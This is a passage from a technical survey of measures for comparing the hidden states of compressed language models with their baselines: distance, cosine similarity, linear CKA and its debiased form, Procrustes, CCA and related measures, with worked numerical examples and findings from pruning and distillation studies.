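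**Subtracting the mean** removes the component that all positions share. If each network's own mean is subtracted, the comparison misses any constant shift caused by compression. Subtracting the baseline's mean from both networks preserves that shift. Extreme tokens can distort the mean. In a 256-token text, a single entry of 2,600 moves that feature's average by about 10, which is fifty times the size of a typical entry in LLaMA2-7B. Subtracting the mean also doesn't correct for features with very high variance. Timkey and van Schijndel found that it made cosines match human ratings of word similarity better in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

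**Standardizing** also divides each feature by its standard deviation. It gave the most consistent improvement in their tests, with early BERT layers the main exception. But every feature then counts equally, including features that barely vary and may be mostly noise. When comparing two networks, both should use the baseline's means and standard deviations, because otherwise the correction may cancel some of the changes the comparison is supposed to reveal.

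**Removing the top principal components**, the directions along which hidden states vary most, requires choosing how many to remove. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested removal on 19 models that turn text into vectors. In the nine most anisotropic models, removing ten directions raised the correlation between cosine and human labels from 0.324 to 0.417. In the other ten, it lowered the correlation by 0.014 because the leading directions contained useful information. Replacing each vector's entries with their ranks, which needs no statistics from other texts, improved the correlation by 0.053 in the anisotropic models. These tests compare different texts within one model, so they don't show which correction is best for measuring the fidelity of a compressed network.

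Excluding extreme tokens is simple, but it can hide serious damage. If compression removed LLaMA2-7B's massive activations, the model would be useless, yet the comparison could miss this because it leaves out the affected tokens. Reporting those tokens separately avoids the problem.

**Reporting a floor** means giving the unmodified cosine alongside a reference value, the mean of cos(a_i, b_j) over mismatched positions i ≠ j. This requires no extra run of either network. Ethayarajh used a similar baseline within a single model, subtracting the average cosine of random words from each score. If unrelated words have an average cosine of 0.99, two vectors with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than those of a typical unrelated pair.

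One can also rescale the cosine c with the floor f, as (c − f)/(1 − f), so that 0 means no more similar than mismatched positions. A cosine of 0.95 becomes 0.94 if the floor is 0.2, but only 0.75 if the floor is 0.8. Each layer needs its own floor, and the result depends on the choice of mismatched pairs. A floor also doesn't show whether a few features account for most of the similarity.

Cosines between estimated directions need a different reference value. Interpretability researchers often estimate a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average hidden state on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. Two estimates from different prompts won't match perfectly even if the model is the same. According to Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, their expected cosine is about

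1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d,

where n is the number of prompts of each kind and ρ is the distance between the two averages, divided by the typical spread of one feature. The two estimates each use half of the prompts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 89 prompts of each kind, the formula gives 0.982.

Varshney then compared the direction in the full-precision model with the one in quantized copies. The cosine was 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.965 at 4 bits. Within the 4-bit model, directions estimated from separate halves of the prompts had a cosine of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so sampling noise was unlikely to explain the 0.965. Chhabra and Khalili had earlier reported 0.996 for a compressed Llama-2-7B, but Varshney argues that this figure can't be interpreted because they didn't give the number of prompts. Per-position cosines don't have this problem, since they compare individual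 hidden states rather than estimates.

### Cosine between layers of one network

Many papers on compression use cosine similarity for something else: comparing two layers of the same network to decide which layers to remove. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, define a layer's Block Influence as one minus the mean cosine between its input and its output. They remove the layers with the lowest scores, since those turn the hidden state least. (Some later papers, including *Prune&Comp* (2025), use the same name for the cosine itself, so a high score there marks a layer for removal.)

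A high cosine between the hidden states before and after a layer means that the layer changes the hidden state little. It does not show that a compressed network is faithful to its baseline. Values near 1 are normal because each layer adds its output to a residual stream that often has a much larger norm. Cosine has an advantage over distance for choosing which layers to remove, because distance would favour removing early layers, where hidden states have small norms. In *PDTrim* (2025), cosine worked better than Euclidean distance or the dot product for choosing what to prune.

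Men and colleagues removed 10 of the 40 layers of LLaMA 2-13B, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 55.0 to 52.2. Scores on tasks that involve writing can fall far more. Removing 27% of LLaMA 2-7B's parameters reduced its score on the summarization benchmark XSum from 19.4 to 0.7.

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) remove a block of consecutive layers. To choose the block, they measure the angle between its input and output at the last token, divide it by π, and pick the block with the smallest result. With some fine-tuning afterwards to repair the mismatch caused by the removal, Llama-2-70B could lose up to about half of its layers before its accuracy on question answering collapsed, but mathematical reasoning got worse with any amount of pruning.

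A small rotation can still be important. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that removing the layer that rotates the hidden state least can reduce a transformer's accuracy on a dataset from perfect to zero, however small that rotation is. In their construction, later layers amplify the small change, while other layers make large changes that don't affect the answer. Something similar happens in OLMo, an open language model, where layer 16 barely rotates the hidden state but removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets.

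Across three models, the absolute correlation between cosine scores and the effect of removing a layer ranged from 0.15 to 0.46. Testing each removal directly is more reliable but takes much more compute, and the best choice of layers varies between tasks. Cosine can also outperform other scores that take little compute. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Block Influence, which is based on cosine similarity, chose layers to remove better than the per-layer score that the paper derives from its own measure of depth.

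*Beyond Adjacent Layers* (Usama and Jung, 2026) uses cosine similarity to compare every pair of layers. For each text, the method averages each layer's hidden states over all positions, then takes the cosine between these averages. A clustering algorithm groups similar layers, even if they are not adjacent. The method keeps the layer with the highest Block Influence in each group, removes the rest and fine-tunes the resulting model. With half the layers removed, perplexity was lower than with ShortGPT on 12 of 13 models, but it still rose considerably. On Qwen2.5-7B, it went from 6.7 to 26.7, compared with 44.9 for ShortGPT.

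In four of the 13 models, cosine put 46% to 58% of the layers into a single group, from which the compressed network would keep only one layer. To avoid this, the method switches to linear CKA if one group contains more than 40% of the layers or the group sizes are too uneven overall. Using cosine anyway would have raised perplexity for those four models by an average of 25.3. For the other nine, perplexity was lower with cosine than with CKA, by an average of 9.3. The oversized groups might be due to a large component shared by many layers, which would raise the cosine between all of them, whereas CKA subtracts the mean first.

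## Similarity of whole sets of activations: linear CKA and related measures

Linear CKA compares the hidden states at different token positions within each network, then measures how well the two networks' patterns of similarity match. It doesn't directly compare their hidden states for the same token. If the baseline has similar hidden states for "cat" and "dog" and a very different one for "seventeen", a faithful copy should too, even if it represents them along different axes. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed the measure for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, adapting it from earlier statistical work.

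### How to calculate it

1. Center the columns. In each network, subtract from every feature its average over all positions. From here on, H_A and H_B are the centered activation matrices.
2. Take the dot product of the hidden states at every pair of positions. This gives an N-by-N matrix for each network, K_A = H_A H_Aᵀ and K_B = H_B H_Bᵀ.
3. Multiply the matching entries of K_A and K_B and add up the products. The sum equals the trace tr(K_A K_B).
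4. Divide by ‖K_A‖_F ‖K_B‖_F.

Linear CKA is therefore the cosine similarity of two long vectors, each listing all the pairwise similarities in one network. (Papers often write the sum in step 3, divided by (N − 1)², as HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. The factor cancels in step 4.)

In an example with four positions and two features, the baseline's hidden states are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), which already average to zero. A compressed network loses the second feature, so its hidden states are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 0). K_A and K_B have the same four entries for the first two positions, each 4 or −4, and every other entry of K_B is zero, so the sum in step 3 is 4 · 16 = 64. The norms of K_A and K_B are √68 and 8, so the CKA is 64 / (√68 · 8) ≈ 0.97.

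There is an equivalent formula that uses features instead of pairs of positions. The trace of a product stays the same when its first factor moves to the end, so

tr(H_A H_Aᵀ H_B H_Bᵀ) = tr(H_Bᵀ H_A H_Aᵀ H_B) = ‖H_Bᵀ H_A‖²_F.

Setting H_B equal to H_A in the same identity shows that ‖K_A‖_F = ‖H_Aᵀ H_A‖_F. Therefore

CKA = ‖H_Bᵀ H_A‖²_F / (‖H_Aᵀ H_A‖_F ‖H_Bᵀ H_B‖_F).

Each entry of H_Bᵀ H_A is proportional to the covariance between one feature of the compressed network and one feature of the baseline. The numerator is a sum of squares, so CKA can't be negative. The feature form also saves memory on long texts. With 256,000 positions and a width of 4,096, each pairwise matrix has about 66 billion entries, while each feature matrix has 16.8 million.

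### What it ignores

Adding the same vector to every hidden state doesn't change CKA, because centering removes it. Rotations don't change it either. If Q is orthogonal, the pairwise matrix of H_B Q is H_B Q Qᵀ H_Bᵀ, which equals K_B. Reordering features or flipping their signs has no effect for the same reason. If SliceGPT or QuaRot has only rotated a model, its CKA with the original is therefore exactly 1. Multiplying all of H_B by a nonzero number c also leaves CKA unchanged, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by c². The two networks can have different widths, since both pairwise matrices are N by N.

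Cosine similarity doesn't change when the hidden state at each position is rescaled by a different factor, but CKA is only invariant to rescaling the whole matrix by a single factor, although both are sometimes called magnitude-invariant. Suppose a compressed network in the example above keeps the first two hidden states and makes the last two ten times as long, (0, 10) and (0, −10). The cosine similarity is 1 at every position, but the CKA is only 0.28. This change is equivalent to multiplying the second feature by ten, so CKA isn't invariant to rescaling individual features either. Normalization layers rescale both positions and features, so the CKA of two residual streams can change after normalization.

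### Large directions count most

Principal components show which differences CKA is sensitive to. Let λ_A^i be the variance of the baseline's hidden states along its i-th component, and let u_A^i be the vector of N scores that the positions have on that component, scaled to length 1. With the same notation for the compressed network, Kornblith and colleagues write

CKA = Σ_i Σ_j λ_A^i λ_B^j (u_A^i · u_B^j)² / ( √Σ_i (λ_A^i)² · √Σ_j (λ_B^j)² ).

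Each pair of components counts in proportion to the product of their variances. A component with ten times the variance of another therefore counts a hundred times as much when both networks share it.

This has a direct consequence for low-rank compression. If a compressed network keeps the first k components exactly and loses the rest, the formula reduces to

CKA = √( Σ_{i≤k} λ_i² / Σ_i λ_i² ).

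Suppose a layer has 768 components, and the variance of component i is proportional to 1/i. Keeping only the first ten would preserve 41% of the variance, but the linear CKA between the original and truncated activations would be 0.97.

CKA can be high when two networks span different subspaces and low when they span the same one, although it is sometimes described as measuring whether the subspaces match. In the four-position example, the network that lost a whole dimension scored 0.97, while the one that only stretched a dimension, and so spans the same subspace as the baseline, scored 0.28.

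Kornblith and colleagues defend this weighting, arguing that large components are consistent between networks trained from different random weights, that gradient descent learns along them first, and that they largely determine the distances between inputs. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer of another was the corresponding one. With linear CKA, it was 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for several measures based on canonical correlation. The gap was much smaller in transformers, where every measure had some success. They also found that the networks shared few directions. In the 64-unit last hidden layer, the shared subspace had about ten dimensions, matching the number of image classes.

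### Small samples

CKA can be well above zero even when two sets of activations are unrelated. We can estimate how far above zero by assuming that H_A and H_B contain independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and ignoring the small effect of centering.

- Each of the d² entries of H_Bᵀ H_A is a sum of N random products. Its expected square is N, so the expected numerator is d²N.
- In H_Aᵀ H_A, the d diagonal entries are sums of squares, with an expected square of N² + 2N. The other d(d − 1) entries have an expected square of N. The total is dN(N + d + 1).

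The denominator is the product of two norms that each have this expected square, so CKA is about d²N / (dN(N + d + 1)), or d/(N + d + 1). With 1,000 positions and a width of 768, this is 0.43.

In the pairwise form, the bias comes from the diagonal entries. The dot product of a hidden state with itself is about d in both networks, so the N diagonal entries contribute about Nd² to the sum in step 3. This is the entire expected numerator, because the products for different positions average out to zero.

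Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes the bias smaller. The same calculation then gives R/(N + R + 1), where R = (Σλ)²/Σλ² is the participation ratio, a measure of the effective number of directions in which the activations vary. If R is 20 and N is 1,000, unrelated activations score about 0.02.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) demonstrate the problem in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. CKA rose steadily with the number of columns. The approximation they cite for matrices of unequal width gives 0.07 for 10 columns and 0.71 for 250,000. They then compared image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at the same pictures. Shuffling the scans so that they no longer matched the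 pictures barely changed the CKA.

The usual correction replaces each of the three sums in CKA (one in the numerator, two in the denominator) with an unbiased estimate. Set the diagonals of K_A and K_B to zero, let k_i and l_i be the sums of row i in the resulting matrices, and let T be the sum of the products of their matching entries. The estimate is

HSIC₁ = [ T + (Σ_i k_i)(Σ_i l_i) / ((N − 1)(N − 2)) − 2 Σ_i k_i l_i / (N − 2) ] / ( N(N − 3) ).

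Dropping the diagonal removes the comparison of each position with itself, and the other two terms redo the centering without the diagonal. Debiased CKA averages about zero for unrelated data, so it can be slightly negative, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out. In Murphy and colleagues' tests, it was zero for random and shuffled data. Debiased CKA can also be calculated in batches by averaging HSIC₁ across the batches before taking the ratio.

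Noise makes the correction more important. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding random noise to a model's representations raised the uncorrected CKA. Compression also adds noise, so with few positions an uncorrected score could overstate how similar a badly damaged copy is to the baseline.

The debiased version can be far too low when the data includes only a sample of the neurons, according to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025). This is a serious problem for brain recordings but rarely for compressed networks, where every feature is available. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proposes a related distance that can be estimated without either bias.

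Using more positions also works. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models was stable with 10,000 images. For language models, thousands of tokens from a few texts are less informative than the same number from many texts, because neighbouring tokens share a context.

### GPT-2 and its distilled student

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) used the debiased version in *What Survives Distillation?*, which compares GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2. DistilGPT-2 has six layers, initialized from every other layer of GPT-2's twelve, and both models have a width of 768. They ran 1,000 short stories through each model and averaged the hidden states over each story, so N was 1,000. With this N and width, uncorrected CKA would give unrelated isotropic data a score of 0.43.

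The results depended heavily on which layers were paired. The student's last layer had a CKA of 0.314 with the teacher's layer 5 (counting from 0) but 0.790 with the teacher's last layer. With layers matched by relative depth, CKA was 0.9998 at the start and averaged 0.921, and mean cosine similarity was 0.977. The student therefore seems to go through roughly the same stages as the teacher in fewer layers.

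They also tested two tasks for which earlier research had identified the attention heads responsible in GPT-2. In the first, the model completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" with the right name. GPT-2 ranked the right name higher in 94.8% of cases, but DistilGPT-2 did so in only 35.2%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. In the second, the model completes a range of years with a later year. Accuracy fell only from 94.0% in GPT-2 to 87.3% in DistilGPT-2, where a head in layer 4 did the job of one in GPT-2's layer 9.

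A mean CKA of 0.92 did not show that the compressed model had lost one ability and kept the other. However, the scores came from averages over whole stories, and the name task depends on information at one position in a particular kind of sentence. CKA calculated at the last token of the test sentences might have shown more.

### Outliers

One extreme position can determine the CKA. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They take two identical copies of a set of activations and move some of the points in one copy by the same vector. As these points move further away, CKA approaches a limit that is usually small. If only one point moves, and it started at a typical distance from the mean, the limit is about √R/N, where R is the participation ratio and N is the number of points. With 10,000 points and a participation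 ratio of 20, the limit is about 0.0004.

They tested this on the last hidden layer of an image classifier by moving the activations for all images of one class further away from the others. The CKA between the original and changed activations soon fell to almost zero, although a single linear classifier could still classify both sets with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations for just one image out of 10,000 had the same effect, but they had to be moved much further.

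They also trained a network to change the CKA between its own layers while keeping its outputs the same. Its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they made all the layers as similar as possible, and to 85.4% when they instead made them as different as possible. They could also make the grid of CKA scores look like a Christmas tree or a carrot. In the version with similar layers, training had pushed part of one class far away from everything else, much as in the proof. A high score is therefore weaker evidence when CKA was a training target, as it is in some compression methods.

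Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit CKA and that many applications may never encounter these changes. They are most concerned about models whose training is unknown, and they recommend using several measures together.

Extreme points do occur naturally, though. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) studied very deep or wide image classifiers in which long runs of layers had almost identical CKA scores. A small group of images with very large activations caused the pattern. These images shared a simple property, such as a blue background in one network and a white background in another trained from different random weights. Leaving out the 10% of images with the strongest effect removed the pattern in all three networks they examined, and in one of them 1% was enough. The high scores were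 accurate in that the layers did share a dominant direction, but they reflected only a few of the images.

In language models, massive activations probably have the same effect. Suppose a 256-token text has one hidden state of length 2,000 and 255 of length 13, roughly as in LLaMA2-7B. If a compressed copy keeps the long vector, its CKA will be above 0.99 even if the other 255 hidden states are unrelated to the baseline's. If it loses the long vector and keeps everything else, CKA will drop to about 0.02. That drop would be a useful warning, since LLaMA2-7B doesn't work without its massive activations, but a high score wouldn't show whether the other hidden states match. Reporting the extreme tokens separately helps, as it does with cosine similarity.

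### Small directions that affect behaviour

CKA can also miss damage to directions with little variance. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested this in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They removed principal components from the last-layer activations of BERT, an early language model, starting with those with the least variance. At each stage they trained a linear classifier on the remaining components to judge whether film reviews were positive. They counted the damage as detectable once a similarity measure gave a larger difference than it did between two BERT models trained from different random weights.

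| Measure | Components removed before detection | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0% | 80% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50%, so most of the useful information was gone by the time CKA showed a difference. Low-rank compression tends to remove these small components.

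The threshold in this test is generous, however, because two separately trained networks already differ a good deal. A copy made from the baseline's own weights should have a CKA very close to 1, so a drop to 0.97 could be a warning sign even if separately trained networks typically score lower.

Projection-weighted CCA detected the damage earliest but had the opposite weakness. It placed layer 7 of one BERT model further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own network. Ding and colleagues tested how well each measure's scores tracked differences in accuracy. CKA had the highest rank correlation on the film-review task when the models differed in depth and random starting weights, at 0.905, against 0.890 for Procrustes and 0.829 for projection-weighted CCA. It had the lowest when they differed in how many components were missing, at 0.751, against 0.860 for Procrustes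 and 0.870 for projection-weighted CCA. No measure's correlation exceeded 0.25 on two harder tests of unusual inputs.

### Measures with other invariances

The alternatives to CKA differ mainly in which changes to the activations leave their scores the same. The table follows the classification in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), with centering added for Procrustes.

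| Measure | Ignores a shift | Ignores rotation | Ignores one overall scale | Ignores any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-position distance | No | No | No | No |
| Cosine similarity | No | No | Yes | No |
| Procrustes, centered | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Procrustes, centered and normalized | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
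| Representational similarity analysis | Depends on version | Depends on version | Yes | No |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Depends on version | Yes | Yes | No |

**Orthogonal Procrustes distance** rotates one activation matrix to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining distance:

min_Q ‖H_A Q − H_B‖_F, where Q is orthogonal.

If the SVD of H_Aᵀ H_B is UΣVᵀ, the best rotation is Q = UVᵀ, and the squared distance is ‖H_A‖²_F + ‖H_B‖²_F − 2 Σ_i σ_i, where the σ_i are the singular values in Σ.

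Without normalization, Procrustes distance ignores rotation but keeps magnitude. If compression doubles every hidden state, CKA stays at 1, while the Procrustes distance equals the norm of the baseline's centered activations. The Procrustes distance can't be larger than the ordinary Frobenius distance between the centered matrices, because the allowed rotations include no rotation at all. The gap between them measures how much of the mismatch a rotation can explain. After the rotation, one can also calculate cosine similarity at each position, even for networks without shared coordinates.

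Procrustes distance is more sensitive to small components than CKA. Ding and colleagues consider two networks whose components match but have different singular values, s_i and t_i. The squared Procrustes distance is Σ(s_i − t_i)². In CKA, the corresponding terms are s_i² t_i², so the largest values have much more influence.

**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** finds the weighted sum of the baseline's features and the weighted sum of the compressed network's features that correlate most strongly across positions. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations or their squares. Of these measures, CCA comes closest to testing whether the two networks' features span the same subspace. In the four-position example, the network with the stretched feature scores 1, and the network that lost a feature scores 0.5 because it has one perfect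 correlation out of a possible two.

CCA gives small, noisy directions as much weight as large ones. It also needs more positions than features. Kornblith and colleagues prove that when there are at least as many features as positions, any measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same score for every pair of full-rank activation matrices. Two variants of CCA reduce the influence of noise. SVCCA first discards the smallest components, usually keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance, and projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of the original activations.

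**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** comes from neuroscience. Like CKA, it builds a table of similarities between all pairs of inputs for each network, but it often uses correlations or cosines instead of dot products. It then correlates the two tables. With cosines, the score doesn't depend on rotations or on the length of each hidden state, so one very long vector can't dominate the result. Rotation can change the score when RSA uses correlations between hidden states, because a correlation subtracts each hidden state's average over features.

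**Nearest-neighbour overlap** finds the k positions closest to each position in each network and calculates the fraction of neighbours that the two lists share. The Jaccard version divides the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear in either list. If the baseline's three nearest neighbours are positions 4, 9 and 12 and the compressed network's are 4, 9 and 30, the Jaccard score is 2/4. Moving one point far away changes only the lists that include it, so this measure is much less sensitive to outliers than CKA, but it also isn't affected by large movements that leave the neighbours unchanged. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula for CKNNA, which calculates CKA using only pairs of positions that are near neighbours in both networks.

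### The ReSi benchmark

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) compared 24 measures in *ReSi*, using 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Two of the benchmark's six tests use models that differ only in random seed and check whether the ones with less similar activations also differ more in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three others check whether the measure can distinguish groups of models trained on different data: with some labels randomized, with misleading shortcuts to the answer, or with altered inputs. The last test checks whether layers that are further apart in a network get lower similarity scores.

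No measure was best overall. Linear CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph networks. Nearest-neighbour overlap ranked first for images. Even within one model and dataset, the ranking changed from test to test. These are the results for BERT on film reviews, where higher is better:

| Test | Linear CKA | Procrustes, normalized | Procrustes, not normalized | Neighbour overlap |
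|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference (correlation) | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Prediction difference (correlation) | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Randomized labels (group separation) | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Shortcuts (group separation) | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Altered inputs (group separation) | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Layer order (correlation) | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

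All four measures track differences in predictions much better than differences in accuracy, as expected, since two models can reach the same accuracy with different mistakes. The two Procrustes columns differ only in whether the measure discards overall magnitude. Keeping the magnitude raised the score for detecting randomized labels from 0.49 to 0.86, but lowered the score for altered inputs from 0.52 to 0.43.

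The ranking may not hold for compressed models. The ReSi benchmark includes no pruned, quantized or low-rank copies, and it uses only the last hidden layer except in the layer-order test. Shivagunde and colleagues apply linear CKA to separately trained low-rank networks, which is closer to what ReSi tests. When a copy shares the baseline's coordinates, ignoring rotations is unnecessary and can hide real errors, because the later layers' weights still depend on the original axes.

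## When the three measures agree and when they disagree

Distance, cosine similarity and CKA can give conflicting scores for the same compressed network because each ignores different changes to the activations. The table lists some simple changes and their effect on each score.

| Change | Mean distance | Mean cosine | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate the compressed network's hidden states | Changes | Changes | Same |
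| Rotate both networks' hidden states in the same way | Same | Same | Same |
| Add one vector to all of the compressed network's hidden states | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Add one vector to all hidden states in both networks | Same | Changes | Same |
| Multiply the compressed network's hidden states by one positive number | Changes | Same | Same |
| Multiply each of them by a different positive number | Changes | Same | Changes |
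| Multiply one feature of the compressed network by a number | Changes | Changes | Changes |

A measure can't distinguish two sets of activations that differ only by a change it ignores. Klabunde and colleagues therefore argue that a measure should ignore exactly the changes that don't matter in the case at hand. For example, it makes no sense to ignore rotations if the axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark".

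CKA has to respond to the change in the last row. Kornblith and colleagues note that a measure unaffected by both rotations and the rescaling of single features must also be unaffected by every invertible linear map, because the SVD factors any such map into a rotation, a rescaling of single features and another rotation. Such a measure would need more positions than features, as CCA does.

### Six small cases

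Each case below has four positions and two features. In the doubled, rotated and tripled cases, the baseline's hidden states are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1).

| Case | Mean distance | Mean relative distance | Mean cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every vector doubled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated by 90° | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |
| Rotated by 90°, then (10, 0) added in both networks | 1.41 | 0.14 | 0.995 | 1 |
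| Two of the four vectors tripled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Small feature deleted | 1 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.99995 |
| Scrambled, with (10, 0) added in both networks | 1.21 | 0.13 | 0.998 | 0 |

Doubling each hidden state moves it by its own length, which is 1, without changing its direction. CKA does not depend on overall scale, so only the distance changes.

A rotation by 90 degrees turns (1, 0) into (0, 1). The difference is (1, −1), so the distance is √2, and the dot product is zero. The distance and dot product are the same at the other three positions. Distance and cosine similarity are no better than for unrelated vectors of the same length, but the rotation preserves the dot products between positions, so CKA is 1.

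Adding (10, 0) to every hidden state in both networks changes the baseline's first vector to (11, 0) and the compressed network's to (10, 1). They are still 1.41 apart, but their cosine is now 110 / (11 · √101), or 0.995, as it is at the other positions. The high cosine comes entirely from the shared vector. The average cosine between mismatched positions is also 0.995, so by this measure a hidden state is no more similar to its counterpart than to the others.

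In the tripled case, (1, 0) and (−1, 0) become (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and the other two vectors stay the same. The distances are 2, 0, 2 and 0. For CKA, the feature matrices are all diagonal:

- H_Aᵀ H_A has entries 2 and 2.
- H_Bᵀ H_B has entries 18 and 2.
- H_Bᵀ H_A has entries 6 and 2.

CKA is therefore (36 + 4) / (√8 · √328) = 0.78. Mean distance and mean cosine are the same as for the doubled network, so only CKA separates the two cases.

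Larger factors lower CKA further in this example, but never below 0.71. With more positions, a few of them can lower CKA much further. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) disturbed only 2% of the points in a dataset. As the disturbance grew, CKA fell almost to zero on both synthetic and real data, and so did a measure based on nearest neighbours, which one might expect to resist outliers.

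In the deleted-feature example, the baseline's hidden states are (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), and the compressed network sets the second coordinate to 0. Each hidden state moves by 1, about a tenth of its length, and the cosine is 10/√101, or about 0.995. H_Aᵀ H_A has diagonal entries 400 and 4, and the other two matrices have 400 and 0, so CKA is 400² / (√(400² + 4²) · 400), or 0.99995. All three measures indicate a close match, but the compressed hidden states have lost the information in the second coordinate, which could have been whether a sentence was negated.

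Something similar can happen with real data. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, started from random numbers and adjusted them to maximize their similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. In one set of recordings, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. The artificial data reached a CKA close to 1, but a classifier identified the monkey's task less accurately from the artificial data than from the recordings.

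Procrustes distance gives small components more weight than CKA does, so it is better at revealing such losses. Cloos and colleagues convert it to a score from 0 to 1. With the feature deleted, that score is 0.94, compared with 0.99995 for CKA.

In the scrambled case, the baseline's hidden states are (11, 0), (10, 1), (9, 0) and (10, −1), and the compressed network's are (11, 0), (9, 0), (11, 0) and (9, 0). The compressed network gives the same hidden state to each pair of positions on opposite sides of the baseline's mean. After centering, every entry of H_Bᵀ H_A is zero, so CKA is 0. Yet distance and cosine are both better here than in the rotated case with the same added vector, even though a rotation about the mean would recover the baseline exactly in that case.

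### Combinations that can't occur

A hidden state can't be close to the baseline's and point in a very different direction. If the angle between them is θ, and θ is below 90 degrees, the relative distance is at least sin θ, however long the compressed vector is. At 90 degrees or more it is at least 1. A relative distance of 0.1 therefore guarantees a cosine of at least 0.995. For averages over positions, the guarantee is weaker:

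mean cosine ≥ 1 − 2 · (mean relative distance).

The reverse isn't true, since a cosine of 1 is compatible with any distance.

*Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant* (2026) plots squared relative distance against one minus the cosine, to show errors of scale and direction separately. The two axes aren't independent, although the paper calls them orthogonal. Relative distance already includes the direction error, so no point can have a small relative distance and a poor cosine. Plotting the ratio of the two norms against the angle would separate the scale error from the direction error.

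Small distances don't guarantee a high CKA either, as the scrambled case shows. Small distances between mean-centered activations are better evidence, because they imply a small Procrustes distance. When Cloos and colleagues optimized two scores at once, they found that a high Procrustes score forced CKA to be high, but not the reverse.

### Truncating a single layer

Truncating one linear layer to low rank can't make relative distance and cosine similarity disagree at any position if the layer still receives the baseline's exact inputs, because each measure then determines the other.

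Suppose the layer computes y = Wx. Each piece of W's SVD has the form σ_i u_i v_iᵀ, where the vectors u_i have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, as are the v_i. If truncation keeps the first k pieces, define

P = u_1 u_1ᵀ + … + u_k u_kᵀ.

The matrix P projects any vector onto the space spanned by u_1 to u_k. Multiplying W by P keeps the first k pieces and sets the others to zero, so the truncated matrix W' equals PW. The compressed output is therefore Py, the orthogonal projection of the original output y onto that space.

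The part that truncation removes, y − Py, is at right angles to Py. The three vectors y, Py and y − Py thus form a right triangle with y as its longest side. If θ is the angle between y and Py, then

‖Py‖ / ‖y‖ = cos θ and ‖y − Py‖ / ‖y‖ = sin θ.

The norm shrinks by a factor equal to the cosine, and the relative distance is the sine. For example, if y is (12, 5) and truncation removes the second direction, the output becomes (12, 0). Its norm falls from 13 to 12, the cosine is 12/13 = 0.92, and the relative distance is 5/13 = 0.38. (If the layer adds a constant bias to its output, the result applies to the output before the bias.)

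Mean distance and mean cosine can still rank two truncated layers differently. Suppose the first layer has a relative distance of 0.5 at each of two positions, and the second has 0 at one and 0.95 at the other. The second layer has the smaller mean distance (0.475 against 0.5) but also the lower mean cosine (0.66 against 0.87). Averaging the squares avoids this disagreement, because the squared relative distance and the squared cosine add up to 1 at every position.

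The proof also covers methods that take account of the activations. In the whitening method of Wang and colleagues, UΣVᵀ is the SVD of WS, and the truncated matrix is

W' = U · Trunc(Σ) · Vᵀ · S⁻¹.

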